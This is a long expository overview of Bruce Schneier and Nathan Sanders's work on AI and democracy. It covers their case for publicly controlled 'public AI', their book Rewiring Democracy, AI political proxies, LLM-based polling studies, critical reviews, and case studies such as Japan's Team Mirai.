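# Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on AI, Democracy and Public AI

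## The authors and the first case for public AI, 2023 to 2025

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, write together about how artificial intelligence could shift power in a democracy. Their main proposal is public AI, meaning AI models that governments, public institutions or, in some versions, non-profits develop and run under democratic control and for public benefit. These would exist alongside what Schneier and Sanders call corporate AI, the models that OpenAI, Google and other companies run for profit. The two first wrote about AI and political influence in 2021, proposed public AI in the spring of 2023, and set out a mature version of the proposal in their book *Rewiring Democracy* (MIT Press, October 2025).

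Schneier came to the subject from computer security. He became a fellow in 2013–2014 at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society, which still lists him as one. He also lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and is a faculty affiliate of its Belfer Center, which researches science and international affairs. Sanders earned a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics at Harvard, helped lead data science teams at companies such as WarnerMedia, and worked in the Massachusetts legislature as a science policy fellow. The Berkman Klein Center lists him as a fellow in 2020–2021 and a current affiliate. He and Matthew Victor, a law graduate, founded the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement (MAPLE), a free website for testimony on state bills. Northeastern University School of Law announced its launch in April 2023. According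 to NuLawLab, the Northeastern group that incubated MAPLE, the site finds the right recipients in the legislature, prepares the email, and lets users publish their testimony.

Most of the pair's argument concerns foundation models, large general-purpose AI models on which other people build many applications. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) write in *How public AI can strengthen democracy* that one model may handle text, images, sensor readings or financial records, and that developers then adapt it to particular jobs. The basic techniques are well known, but few organisations can use them at full scale, because a single training run cost upward of $100 million in computing alone by the authors' 2023 estimate, and because the people with the necessary skills work mostly for a handful of companies. Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market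 in early 2024, so even a start-up that competes with them usually rents computing from them. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that promotes publicly controlled AI, adds that companies with many users collect feedback that helps them tune the next model. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of some $700 billion in planned AI investment for 2026. That figure covers the whole industry rather than one model, but a government that entered the field now would face far richer competitors than it would have in 2023.

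### From AI lobbyists to a public option

Schneier and Sanders (2023) published their first essay after the release of ChatGPT, *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, in the New York Times that January. It warned about AI lobbying but proposed no remedy. They worried more about targeting than about floods of fake public comments, which were already an old problem. A system that could analyze political networks could pick out the member of Congress with the most leverage over corporate taxation, for example, and the advocacy group with the most influence on that member. It might even estimate the donation needed to sway the group. A chatbot would then write the letters. Human lobbyists already do all this, but their expertise is scarce and expensive, and their firms tend to work within one state. Schneier and Sanders allowed that cheap software might give powerless people a lobbyist of their own,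 but they thought the powerful were more likely to gain most, since lobbying also takes insiders and money.

Their first remedies, in *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (2023), a follow-up published the next month, were familiar: limits on campaign contributions, fuller disclosure of lobbying, and practical help for citizens who want to take part, such as paid leave to testify and childcare at public meetings. MAPLE fits this programme closely. They called regulation of AI essential but vastly insufficient, because the technology moves faster than lawmakers do, and they did not expect software that detects AI-written text to work well enough. The essay does not mention government-built AI. But they described AI systems as tools that people direct, and expected the richest people and groups to have most of the access, which leads easily to the question of who should own the tools.

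In April 2023, Schneier, Sanders and the political scientist Henry Farrell called for an AI public option in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy* (Schneier, Farrell and Sanders, 2023). They compared it to a public health insurance plan that competes with private plans and puts pressure on their prices and features. Companies pay people to rate a model's answers, and those ratings steer the model towards commercial uses such as web search. A public developer could also collect ratings on other tasks, such as explaining a legal proposal or moderating a heated policy discussion, and could make its mistakes in testing, before citizens relied on the model. The three suggested that existing government laboratories, universities or non-profits could provide oversight. They advised starting small, with online town halls on local budgets that use models already available, and predicted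 that politicians who distrust Meta would be even angrier about a government role.

Two months later, Schneier and Sanders (2023) expanded the proposal into a plan for a national programme in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, an essay for Foreign Policy. They asked Congress to fund and direct the development of models that anyone could reuse. They argued that the state could afford this because chips, data centres and consumer applications could stay in private hands. They rejected the cheaper option of buying or licensing a company's model because the public would have no detailed insight into the model's training and no control over it.

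They also conceded that a public model might be worse than private ones and slower to improve, but argued that broader access would make up for this. That argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public model would put competitive pressure on companies, since it can do so only if it is good enough for people to choose. Vincent, Bau and colleagues, who support public AI, recognized this problem in *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) and named irrelevance as perhaps the biggest risk. They thought that even a model that failed to compete might build expertise inside government and serve as a platform for science.

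The Public AI Network writes in its white paper that, to its knowledge, Schneier and Sanders coined the phrase "public AI" in the Foreign Policy essay, although they and Farrell had already written of "public A.I. systems" in April. Vincent and colleagues trace support for the idea further back, to a 2019 New York Times article in which Ben Gansky, Michael Martin and Ganesh Sitaraman called for a public research consortium.

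### What counts as public

Schneier added a theory of trust to the proposal in *AI and Trust* (2023), a Harvard talk he published that December. He separates interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing someone's character, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably because laws and technology make them. A diner who does not know the cook, for example, relies on the health code. People often confuse the two kinds of trust and treat companies as friends. Schneier expected chatbots to make this mistake much more common, because they talk like people and a useful personal assistant has to know almost everything about its user. A chatbot may recommend a hotel because it is the best deal or because the hotel paid the AI company, and a friendly conversation hides the real reason.

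Schneier argued that the market will not correct this, because companies profit from the confusion, and that governments have to create social trust, as they do with contract law and food safety. He wanted transparency and safety laws that bind the companies behind AI systems, and a legal duty on those who hold personal data to act in their clients' interest, as doctors and lawyers must. His last proposal was public AI models.

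He defined the term strictly. A public model needs political accountability, meaning that its builders respond to public demands as well as to customers, and it has to be open for anyone to build on. A corporate model that people may use for free does not qualify, and neither does one that a government has licensed from a company. Nor is it enough for a model to be open source, so that anyone may examine and modify it. Meta's Llama models illustrate this. In December 2024, Schneier and Sanders observed in *Trust Issues in AI* that Meta gave Llama away but kept its training data secret and offered users no say in the next version. They preferred SEA-LION, the Singapore government's model for Southeast Asian languages, and BLOOM, which a research collaboration called BigScience had trained on public computers with freely licensed data.

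BLOOM is a slightly odd example because no state body built it. Schneier and Sanders have wavered about non-profits. In June 2023 they said non-profit and academic models were no substitute for a public option, since donors and leaders can change course without asking the public. By December, Schneier's definition of public AI included models from academia and non-profit groups.

### A federal agency and the argument in the book

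The most concrete plan came in March 2024, when Schneier and Sanders joined Norman Eisen, a lawyer and former ambassador, to propose a federal "Centers for AI Services". The name copies the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs America's public health insurance. The new body would build and maintain foundation models, sell access at a reasonable cost, and perhaps offer a basic chatbot, while private firms made the specialised products. It could hire contractors for much of the work, but the three wanted it to decide which data to train on, how to shape the model's behaviour with feedback, and whose interests come first when harms have to be weighed. They suggested training on public-domain works, licensed content and whatever citizens agreed to contribute.

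For scale, they pointed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with 3,400 staff and an annual budget of $1.65 billion. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees at the time. The comparison is now dated, because such a budget is tiny beside the $700 billion that investors planned to spend in 2026, even if the agency left chips and data centres to others. In a shorter essay the same month, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier (2024) stressed that the public option should counterbalance corporate AI and not replace it.

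Schneier and Sanders bring their arguments together in chapter 40 of *Rewiring Democracy*, *How to build AI for democracy*, which begins with incentives. Corporate developers have to satisfy shareholders, while public developers in a democracy answer to voters, who can remove the politicians in charge. Public developers also need not make a profit, so a government can offer its model free or at cost, as it does with schools and highways. Once people everywhere have that choice, companies must match the public model's transparency, availability and responsiveness to keep their users. In the 2024 essays, the baseline that public AI would set for companies also covered price and quality.

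The chapter makes a separate argument about the state's own use of AI. The authors hold that democratic governments should not make civic decisions with secret and proprietary technology, so an agency that automates part of such a decision needs an alternative to corporate systems. This may be the stronger half of the case because it does not depend on winning over consumers. However, the objection is to secrecy, so a private company that opened its model and training data to inspection would meet much of the demand.

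Schneier and Sanders concede in the chapter that a nation could build public AI around its own values and flaws, and could use it to oppress its citizens. They also accept that Americans are unlikely to trust a Chinese public model, or the Chinese an American one. Public bodies can be corrupted too, though voters at least have some control over them. Non-profits may build public AI, but the cost exposes them to corporate influence. Schneier and Sanders cite OpenAI as a warning, because it started with a public-interest mission, took billions of dollars from Microsoft and abandoned its non-profit model.

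### Other designs

Vincent and colleagues described three institutions that could provide public AI. The first is a public option for language models, like a public option in banking. The second is a national AI agency modelled on a national health service. The third is a set of library-like organisations that give people access to a variety of models and help in using them. The Centers for AI Services would combine the first two. Libraries would presumably cost much less, since they could offer models that others had built, but the public would then not control the training decisions that Sanders and colleagues most wanted it to control.

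The Public AI Network defines public AI by its features, without specifying what kind of institution should provide it. It asks for public access, public accountability and "permanent public goods", by which it means steady funding and protection against private capture. The permanence requirement is relevant to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm.

*Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from Harvard's Ash Center, uses a broader definition of public AI. The definition comes from a Vanderbilt University paper and covers publicly owned cloud infrastructure and data as well as models, and also the regulation of private AI firms as if they were utilities. The primer recommends that government build public alternatives for infrastructure, data and models, and recruit and train its own AI experts. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders had been content to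 leave data centres private. A reader of Schneier's blog asked at the time what would happen if the cloud companies spied on a public model or manipulated it. Public ownership of the computers is one answer to that concern.

It is also a much more expensive one. In *the national security case for public AI*, a set of critical notes on the Vanderbilt paper, Lockwood argues that the public sector cannot replicate what the AI industry has collectively done, and that government cannot solve a shortage of skilled people simply by spending money.

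### Distrust of a state-run model

Readers raised political objections within hours in the comments on *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, the Schneier on Security version of the Foreign Policy essay. One wrote that government has no special supply of noble experts and would hire the same private firms anyway. Another thought censorship by the state was far worse than censorship by one company owner, because the state has so much more power over people. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* later argued more specifically that the designers of a public model must decide which newspapers it should trust, and that the answer might depend on who is president.

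Schneier and Sanders replied that citizens have more say in how a democracy operates than in how a corporation does, especially where companies face little competition, and they judged the risk of leaving AI entirely to Silicon Valley to be too high. They never claimed that the American government was a model of openness or a safe place for data. Their reply is a better answer to the complaint about noble experts than to the one about power, because a government can prosecute the people who use its model and a company, however badly run, cannot. Schneier and Sanders want private models to survive, so a citizen who distrusts the public model could use a private one instead, but not when an agency uses the public model to decide that citizen's own case.

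Sanders and colleagues recognised that control of a public model could change with each administration. They wrote that control must rest with democratic institutions that act in good faith, but did not say how to guarantee that good faith. The Public AI Network went somewhat further. It called for binding oversight of the developers, which a public regulator might provide in a healthy democracy, and named citizens' assemblies as one way to give the people affected a formal voice.

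## The 2025 book on how AI could change democratic institutions

*Rewiring Democracy* makes the case for public AI in chapter 40 of 43. Most of the book surveys what AI could do to democratic institutions, regardless of who builds it. The survey rests on Schneier and Sanders's idea that a democracy is a kind of information system, which takes in what individual citizens want, settles on policies for everyone and then puts them into effect. Nature's review of the book, *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, quotes this definition and rejects it.

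The idea grew out of Schneier's work on how systems fail and how people hack them. On a podcast, Democracy Works' *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), he divided the democratic system into the information people use to form preferences, how they express those preferences, and how government combines them and acts on them. People can manipulate the result by interfering with any of these parts, as they already do through gerrymandering and political money. In this view, a clerk's ruling on a disability claim is as much a part of democracy as an election is, because the clerk is carrying out a group decision.

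The book also sorts AI's effects by speed, scale, scope and sophistication, the four dimensions in which Schneier and Sanders think AI can exceed human capacity. Schneier (2023) had used the same four in *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*. To illustrate speed, Sanders said in a Big Think interview, *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, that tens of thousands of Americans die each year while they wait for disability payments, and that software could decide their claims sooner. An example of scale is the candidate for governor of Tokyo whose AI avatar answered more than 8,000 questions from voters. Scope means range of expertise. A single model can draft laws on both crop-harvesting machinery and street lighting, while a human drafter has only a few specialities. Sophistication is the number of factors a system can weigh at once. Schneier (2024), in *How AI Will Change Democracy*, gave the example of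 trade talks, in which people bargain over a handful of issues because that is all they can keep in mind, while two AI systems might bargain over thousands of variables. He was most interested in cases where a change of degree becomes a change of kind, as when computers made stock trading so fast that it became a different activity.

### Whose power AI amplifies

The book's central claim is that AI amplifies the power of whoever gives it instructions, so the most important question is who instructs it. Sanders gave two examples in an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*. Some of his colleagues in Massachusetts are experimenting with AI that helps groups agree on policy proposals. The ruler of Dubai has promised to use AI for a "comprehensive legislative plan" that spans local and federal law and changes more often than ordinary legislation. Sanders said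 he cannot use ChatGPT to do that, however good the next version is.

Schneier and Sanders expect AI to increase the power of the strong by a larger proportion than that of the weak. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of the book, quotes their view that AI "especially benefits those with the most resources". One reason is unequal access, which already worried them in 2023. A more convincing reason is that AI could give leaders more control over the civil service. New leaders struggle to impose their will on a large bureaucracy, because a policy has to pass through many layers of people who take time to adopt it and may resist. If a model does those people's work, the leader only has to change its instructions. Sanders saw this danger in DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff wanted decisions to be "AI-first". The argument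 holds even if everyone has access to equally good models, because only the leader can instruct the government's models.

### From campaigns to citizens

AI lets campaigns address each voter separately at little cost. It can write a news story or record a podcast for one person, then revise it if that person complains. In the excerpt *Will AI break democracy or fix it?*, Schneier and Sanders expect politicians to try to appear in a million individual feeds instead of on the evening news. A general speech will reach few feeds because few people will care enough about it, but a promised park or a small tax cut will interest somebody. This can help outsiders. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders report that challengers such as Glenn Cook in Georgia and Shamaine Daniels in Pennsylvania used AI in 2024 for personalised robocalls, frequent blog posts and podcasts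 in the candidate's voice. But a larger campaign can use the same tools to flood every feed with half-truths, and a candidate can disown whatever an avatar promised. In January 2026 Sanders thought no American had yet campaigned with AI in a way that felt as new as Barack Obama's use of social media in 2008. He saw more originality in Japan, where the new party Team Mirai was using AI to collect voters' edits to its platform.

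In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) connect AI's role in lawmaking to the balance between branches of government. A legislature that distrusts the executive wants detailed statutes that leave agencies little to decide. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, which found that significant legislation was 65 percent more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. The Supreme Court increased the demand for detail in June 2024 by overturning the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in vague laws. Human drafters have trouble meeting this demand. A model can supply the detail and also check a long bill for inconsistencies, such as the four-word drafting error that nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act in 2015.

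Legislators do not need anyone's permission to start. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a bill on water meters, and the council passed it unchanged without knowing who, or what, had written it. By the end of 2024 a fifth of state legislative staffers in the United States reported using AI, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*

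It is less clear that legislatures will end up stronger. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress also has reasons to stay vague, since vagueness leaves the hard decisions to someone else. A part-time legislator with a good model may no longer need to borrow a lobbyist's text, but the lobbyist could also use AI to find a change of one word or comma that benefits a client, and slip it into a thousand-page bill. According to *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, Chapter 17 also describes AI that works out where lobbyists should direct campaign donations to get a bill passed. This was the pair's original worry in January 2023, and the chapter ends with a prediction that AI will concentrate influence in a powerful elite unless democracies stop it.

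In public administration, AI could change how regulations are enforced. Many companies ignore regulations because they know agencies lack the staff to check. Schneier imagined AI watching cameras in every slaughterhouse for cruelty to animals, and in every warehouse for labour violations. With such monitoring, enforcement would depend much less on the number of inspectors. But in its description of *Rewiring Democracy*, the publisher refers to "automating either the enforcement or neglect of industry regulations", and an administration could instruct the same system to overlook a favoured industry. Ohio has used AI since 2020 to help delete millions of words of outdated or redundant text from its administrative code. Another government could use such a tool to remove every clause that burdens business.

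Schneier and Sanders write that in December 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services began to reward vendors financially for using AI to reject doctors' requests for "wasteful" treatment. They point out that AI could also speed up approval of necessary treatment. Which use to pursue is a political choice. Schneier similarly says that AI could help the tax authority find fraud, but that Congress has decided to underfund the authority and technology cannot undo that decision. His slaughterhouse example has the same weakness, because a government that doesn't want to inspect can leave the cameras off even when cheap enforcement removes the excuse of a small budget.

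Schneier and Sanders observe in *Rewiring Democracy*'s chapter on lawyers that 98 percent of American federal convictions come from plea bargains, often because defendants lack the money or competent counsel to go to trial. By making legal work cheaper, AI could give overworked public defenders more time for each client, but it could also give the government an excuse to assign them more clients or replace them with software. The effect on inequality depends on which lawyers gain most. If AI lets junior lawyers match the best ones, good representation becomes cheaper, but if the best lawyers improve further, wealthy clients gain a larger advantage.

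Cheaper lawsuits could also overwhelm the courts. Suing now costs enough to show that a plaintiff is serious, but once a chatbot can draft the filings, creditors and landlords could file far more liens and evictions. Schneier and Sanders suggest court fees that rise with the number of suits a party files. They acknowledge that AI could instead reduce lawsuits, if better predictions of verdicts persuade more people to settle without suing.

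AI's ability to summarize may be its most useful one for citizens. Massachusetts legislators file about 8,000 bills a year, and Sanders says MAPLE, the testimony website he co-founded, has tried using AI to explain them. AI could also report on council meetings that no journalist attends, or help people apply for benefits, although Schneier notes that governments sometimes make the forms difficult on purpose. Governments can also use this ability to monitor their citizens. Phones already reveal where people are, but someone still has to listen to what they say, and Schneier fears AI will make it possible to listen to everybody.

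### The AI political proxy

Chapter 38, excerpted in AI Frontiers as *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), takes the idea of an assistant for citizens much further. It proposes an AI political proxy that learns one person's political views and advises, speaks or votes for that person. Voters now hold views on many subjects but choose between two candidates, or a few more, so the winner has to guess the rest of their views. Ballot initiatives ask voters about an issue directly, but they can only answer yes or no. If a popular idea fails because of its wording, its supporters may wait years to try again, whereas a legislature can amend a bill and vote on it repeatedly.

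The proxy would learn from the voter's past votes and their earlier conversations with it. Suppose a city holds a vote on raising the sales tax to pay for buses. If the voter has supported every transport levy for ten years, the proxy can infer a yes without asking, but if they have also opposed every sales tax, it asks which matters more. When it guesses wrong, the voter corrects it. Each correction improves the proxy's estimates of the voter's views and of how often it needs to ask, and gives the voter a better idea of how far to trust it. Some people will tolerate more mistakes than others, so each could decide how often the proxy consults them.

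So far this is an improved voting guide. Websites already recommend candidates after asking a few questions, and non-partisan guides explain ballot initiatives. But these guides run to several dense pages per question, so few people could read about hundreds of them. Schneier and Sanders think that with a proxy's help, people could vote on hundreds of items per ballot, and vote more often.

Schneier and Sanders then suggest, "far more speculatively", that voters could authorise their proxies to vote for them. Officials could poll the proxies continuously and offer a long menu of options, rather than wait for an election or limit questions to yes or no. In the bus example, a proxy might report that its owner would accept a quarter-cent tax but not a half-cent one, and would prefer a parking charge to either. "Even more radically", millions of proxies could form a huge legislature, debate bills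 and vote on them, and ask their owners to step in on the issues they cared about most. Other proxies might speak for children, animals or future generations, without necessarily having a vote.

The chapter connects this to research on generative social choice, in which AI systems learn people's preferences and repeatedly generate proposals until they reach ones that a large majority of those people would accept. Schneier and Sanders also warn that a proxy might misjudge what its owner wants, describe a ballot question misleadingly, favour the company that built it, or be hacked. They worry most that people, who work out what they want by arguing with each other, might lose the habit if proxies did the arguing. They say that most of these scenarios are too far off to predict clearly, and that for now they want AI to help people take part themselves.

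### Predicting poll answers

A proxy asks its owner only when it is unsure, so it has to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. Schneier and Sanders suggest that it guess its owner's answers to real or invented questions and check the results. How much checking it would need depends on how often a model is confident and wrong. Their own research on polling offers some evidence of how often that happens.

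In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023), Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write short letters to the editor as various kinds of Americans, each with a numerical score for the writer's position. They combined five ideologies, four age bands, two genders and two racial categories into 80 groups, and collected 100 answers per group on each of seven questions. The 56,000 answers cost about $18, while a human survey of that size would have cost at least a thousand times as much. They compared the answers with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an online survey of about 60,000 Americans. They chose questions on which age, race or gender made a fairly large difference, because a model could answer most American political questions from ideology alone.

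When they grouped the answers by ideology, the model did well on six of the seven questions, at least by correlation:

| Question | Correlation with human answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban abortion in all circumstances | 98% | 6% |
| Approval of the Supreme Court | 97% | 10% or less |
| How safe the police make people feel | 93% | 38% |
| Background checks for young gun buyers | 91% | 29% |
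| More fossil fuel production | 86% | 23% |
| Import of prescription drugs by states | 67% | 31% |

The correlations somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Each compares only five points, from very liberal to very conservative, so a model that gets the order right will score highly even if its numbers are off. On the police question, the model exaggerated how unsafe liberals felt. It also failed to predict that older people feel safer around police than younger people do, and that young people are less supportive of fossil fuels. It predicted a large gap between men and women on abortion, but the gap in the survey was small.

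GPT-3.5's worst failure was on Ukraine. Its training data ended in September 2021, before the Russian invasion. Survey respondents supported American involvement almost uniformly, but the model predicted much less support and predicted that very liberal people would oppose it, apparently because the left had opposed earlier wars. Sanders and colleagues did not propose using simulated answers to decide elections or policy.

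A later model solved part of the problem. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions from the same survey, for 20 demographic groups. They compared having the model answer twenty times as an individual member of a group with having it estimate what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The direct estimate was closer to the human results in 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The simulated individuals were far too alike, and often gave the same answer all twenty times. Other researchers had also found this uniformity. The direct estimates were weakest for conservatives. Some of the survey's results may have been in the training data, which ran to October 2023, several months after the survey came out.

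This is good news for pollsters, who can ask a model for percentages. A proxy has to predict one person's views, which is closer to the method that did badly. Gong and colleagues could also forecast, from the question and the group, roughly how accurate a direct estimate would be, but they could not do this for the simulated individuals. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested a proxy, which would have its owner's record and not just a few demographic labels. That record should help a good deal on familiar issues. It would help less after an event like the invasion of Ukraine, when people's past views are a poor guide and a proxy that failed to detect the change would not check with its owner.

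### The four-part programme

Schneier and Sanders end with a four-part programme: reform the AI ecosystem, resist harmful uses, use AI responsibly in government, and renovate democratic institutions. The first part includes public AI and regulation. They want the law to govern what companies and users do with AI, and to focus less on technical details such as model size. Sanders defends this approach in *AI Is a Power Amplifier* by arguing that the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how much a company can do with far fewer resources, so lawmakers should not try to keep up with each advance. Schneier and Sanders also want penalties large enough to deter, and they want governments to refuse to buy from untrustworthy vendors.

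Schneier and Sanders's main example of an AI use to resist is facial recognition that automates surveillance and builds in bias. But Sanders worries about people who refuse to use AI at all, since their political opponents will have abilities they lack. He prefers the example of the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and won protection from replacement by AI and the right to use it themselves.

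Responsible uses of AI include translation and faster decisions on benefits. Sanders proposes that the law set shorter deadlines for routine decisions and, sensibly, let agencies choose whether to meet them with AI or more staff.

Renovation means repairing the parts of government that AI is likely to strain, such as political advertising rules written without deepfakes in mind. Schneier told Jacobsen that this part felt the most urgent, and that most of the changes it requires are not specific to AI. It may also be the hardest, because the institutions that need repair would have to approve it. When Big Think asked whether there was enough political will for citizens to demand such changes, Schneier said there was not in the United States, because its government "isn't functional in so many ways". He pointed instead to California and the European Union, which have at least passed laws.

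## Reviews of the book and the cases that test it, 2025 to 2026

Most reviewers liked *Rewiring Democracy* and praised its clear writing and many examples. They disagreed most sharply with its premise that democracy is an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions.

### Democracy as an information system

Virginia Eubanks, who reviewed the book for Nature in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, objected that people form their political preferences in the course of governing themselves, rather than arriving with them ready-made, and that officials also make policy when they carry it out. She thought the book's premise implied that disagreements would dissolve if everyone had good data, and countered that some interests are "genuinely incommensurate" and better information will not reconcile them. She also noted that the book's list of democracy's purposes included the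 peaceful transfer of power, majority rule, fair decisions and better outcomes, but left out the prevention of tyranny and the protection of minorities.

Robert Diab made a similar point more gently in a 2026 review. He found the information model useful for asking how AI might help or hinder a particular institution. But he counted prolonged public debates and contentious constitutional lawsuits among the signs of a thriving democracy, though they are hardly efficient. When legislators cannot agree, they often leave a clause vague for the courts to settle later, and better drafting software does not help with that disagreement.

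Schneier and Sanders treat some conflict as a defect. In the AI Frontiers excerpt from the book, they call it a sign of an unstable equilibrium when legislatures repeal, amend and fight over a law for years. They suggest that policies based on a better understanding of what the public wants might last longer and take less political struggle. That could happen where the two sides have misread each other, but it is less likely on abortion, where each side knows quite well what the other wants.

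Some of Schneier and Sanders's allies had similar doubts. Two months before the book came out, Farrell and Han (2025) complained in *AI and Democratic Publics* that research on using AI to aggregate opinions rests on strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. Henry Farrell had co-written the April 2023 essay that called for an AI public option.

Schneier and Sanders anticipated part of the objection. Their chapter on AI political proxies cites Aristotle's view of democracy as a form of self-actualisation. They accept that preferences "don't magically appear in our heads" and that people create them through education and debate. They fear that this habit could atrophy, and that people who came to believe their proxy's version of their views might drift to extremes. The long-term outcome could be worse even if the immediate decisions were better.

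This concession addresses Eubanks's objection to proxies but not her objection to the premise. If debate creates preferences, a definition of democracy that begins with individual preferences leaves out how they form. Schneier and Sanders keep that definition and treat atrophy as a hazard of one application. The concession also does not address interests that no debate will reconcile. Schneier and Sanders argue that proxies would give a more equal say to groups that gerrymandering or low turnout now leaves unrepresented. But a minority can still lose every vote when everyone is counted accurately, which is why Eubanks wanted protection for minorities on the list.

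Their better defence is that most government already happens without public debate. Parents care about schools but seldom read the assigned textbooks, and few citizens know which cases their county court is hearing. A proxy that handled such matters would displace very little discussion. In his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2026) offers a way to tell which tasks to hand over. He distinguishes work, where a forklift is the right tool for moving heavy things, from the gym, where having a robot lift your weights defeats the purpose. He had in mind students who let chatbots write their policy memos. The distinction also answers the reviewer in *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, who found it telling that two AI optimists had made a point of writing their book without AI.

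In politics, under this distinction, AI could speed up a disability payment, while people would still argue over a bus tax. But if Eubanks is right about administration, the clerk who decides disability claims is also making policy, which makes it harder to say which tasks are only work.

David Altman, a political scientist who studies referendums, worries about more frequent ballots. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) agrees that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more common by drafting the laws, organising the signature drives and tailoring the persuasion. He does not oppose such initiatives, which his own research found can act as safety valves. But he imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly funded AI model finds public anxiety about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportation, and fills online forums with invented mothers and retired soldiers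 who support it. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote, and violent protests follow.

Altman's scenario is fiction, but it points to a weakness in the proxy idea. A proxy that learns from its owner's conversations would also learn any belief a campaign had just persuaded its owner to adopt, and would faithfully represent it. Altman calls this kind of future "automated plebiscites" and prefers "augmented deliberation", in which AI supports public debate. To achieve this, he proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits of algorithms and public-interest AI platforms, the last of which is close to Schneier and Sanders's own remedy.

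### AI in court

Schneier and Sanders point out that nobody can see into a judge's mind either. Following a 2019 argument by the law professor Eugene Volokh, they say that people want a court to give a consistent and convincing justification based on valid legal criteria, and that language models can now write one. Their conditions are that the court should disclose the AI's role and the criteria it applies, the parties should consent, and the loser should be able to turn to a human reviewer.

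Diab replied that human judgment is opaque in a different way. He argued that people accept a verdict partly because other people reached it by weighing the moral and social circumstances as a whole, while a model works by statistical prediction. He doubted that disclosure and appeals would be enough to maintain confidence in courts that relied heavily on AI. Diab offers no survey to support this claim about what the public will accept, but Schneier and Sanders can hardly dismiss it, since they write that "citizen acceptance and trust in AI matters as much as AI capabilities". Sinéad Gibney, a member of the Irish parliament who reviewed the book warmly for the Irish Times, took that sentence as the book's core message.

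A model's written opinion may also not reflect how it reached its decision because, as Schneier and Sanders admit, even the engineers who build AI systems cannot explain their output. Yet they argue that people can study an AI more closely than a human brain. Both claims can be true, because a court could measure a model's bias without explaining any single ruling. It could run the model on a thousand copies of a case that differ only in the defendant's race, which it cannot do with a judge. Eubanks thought Schneier and Sanders exaggerated the difference between AI and people, because researchers have long studied human bias and people do change their attitudes.

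Consent may be the most important condition. Two companies that let an AI settle their minor disputes in seconds risk little if the loser can appeal to a person. A tenant facing eviction may be less free to refuse, especially if the alternative is a long wait for a judge. Schneier and Sanders themselves warn that companies selling AI arbitration would have an incentive to favour powerful clients.

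Diab found the book more convincing on public administration, where it compares AI with existing bureaucracies rather than ideal ones. Schneier and Sanders also discuss failures such as Australia's "Robodebt" affair, in which the government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people to repay benefits.

### Team Mirai

*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* complains that Schneier and Sanders "catalog products and deployments without evaluating how well they actually perform". The five longer case studies they published in The Renovator between January and September 2026 allow a fairer test of this complaint than the book's short examples do. The first is about Team Mirai, a Japanese party whose founder, Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo using an AI avatar. The last is about using AI to write a constitution for the US Virgin Islands.

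In 2024 Anno, a software engineer, came fifth of 56 candidates in that race, with more than 150,000 votes. In July 2025 he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament, and his new party received over 1.5 million votes nationally. In February 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026), the party won nearly four million votes and 11 seats in the lower house.

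In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) describe the party's AI interviewer, which asks voters for an opinion, then their reasons, then how their view would apply to particular cases. In a forty-minute session on a bill to shrink the Diet, it asked what the respondent would think if the change affected only the seats filled by proportional representation. The respondent was not interested in such details and insisted that the Diet had to show it could reform itself. The party's software condensed more than 36,000 messages from this consultation into thirteen findings, with citations to individual interviews. The interviews partly answer Eubanks, because people may well come out of them with a clearer or different opinion, though they have been arguing with a machine rather than with neighbours who disagree with them.

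By 7 December 2025 the party had logged about 8,200 interviews totaling some 5,000 hours, an average of 37 minutes each. But Schneier and Sanders say most conversations are short, so a minority of very long sessions must account for much of the total time. Even if the number of interviews doubled before the February election, it would equal less than half a percent of the party's votes.

Voters can also propose changes to the manifesto. In 2024 they had to do so on GitHub, a site where programmers edit shared code, and Anno accepted 87 changes, some of them merely technical. One user suggested public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and saw it in the platform a day later. The team then made suggesting changes far easier by building a chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed amendment. The party's next manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98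 percent of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, including 190 from the chatbot. It accepted about 2 percent of the suggestions made through the chatbot and most of the 200 or so that arrived by other routes. Schneier and Sanders do not say whether the rejected suggestions were poor, repetitive or unwelcome.

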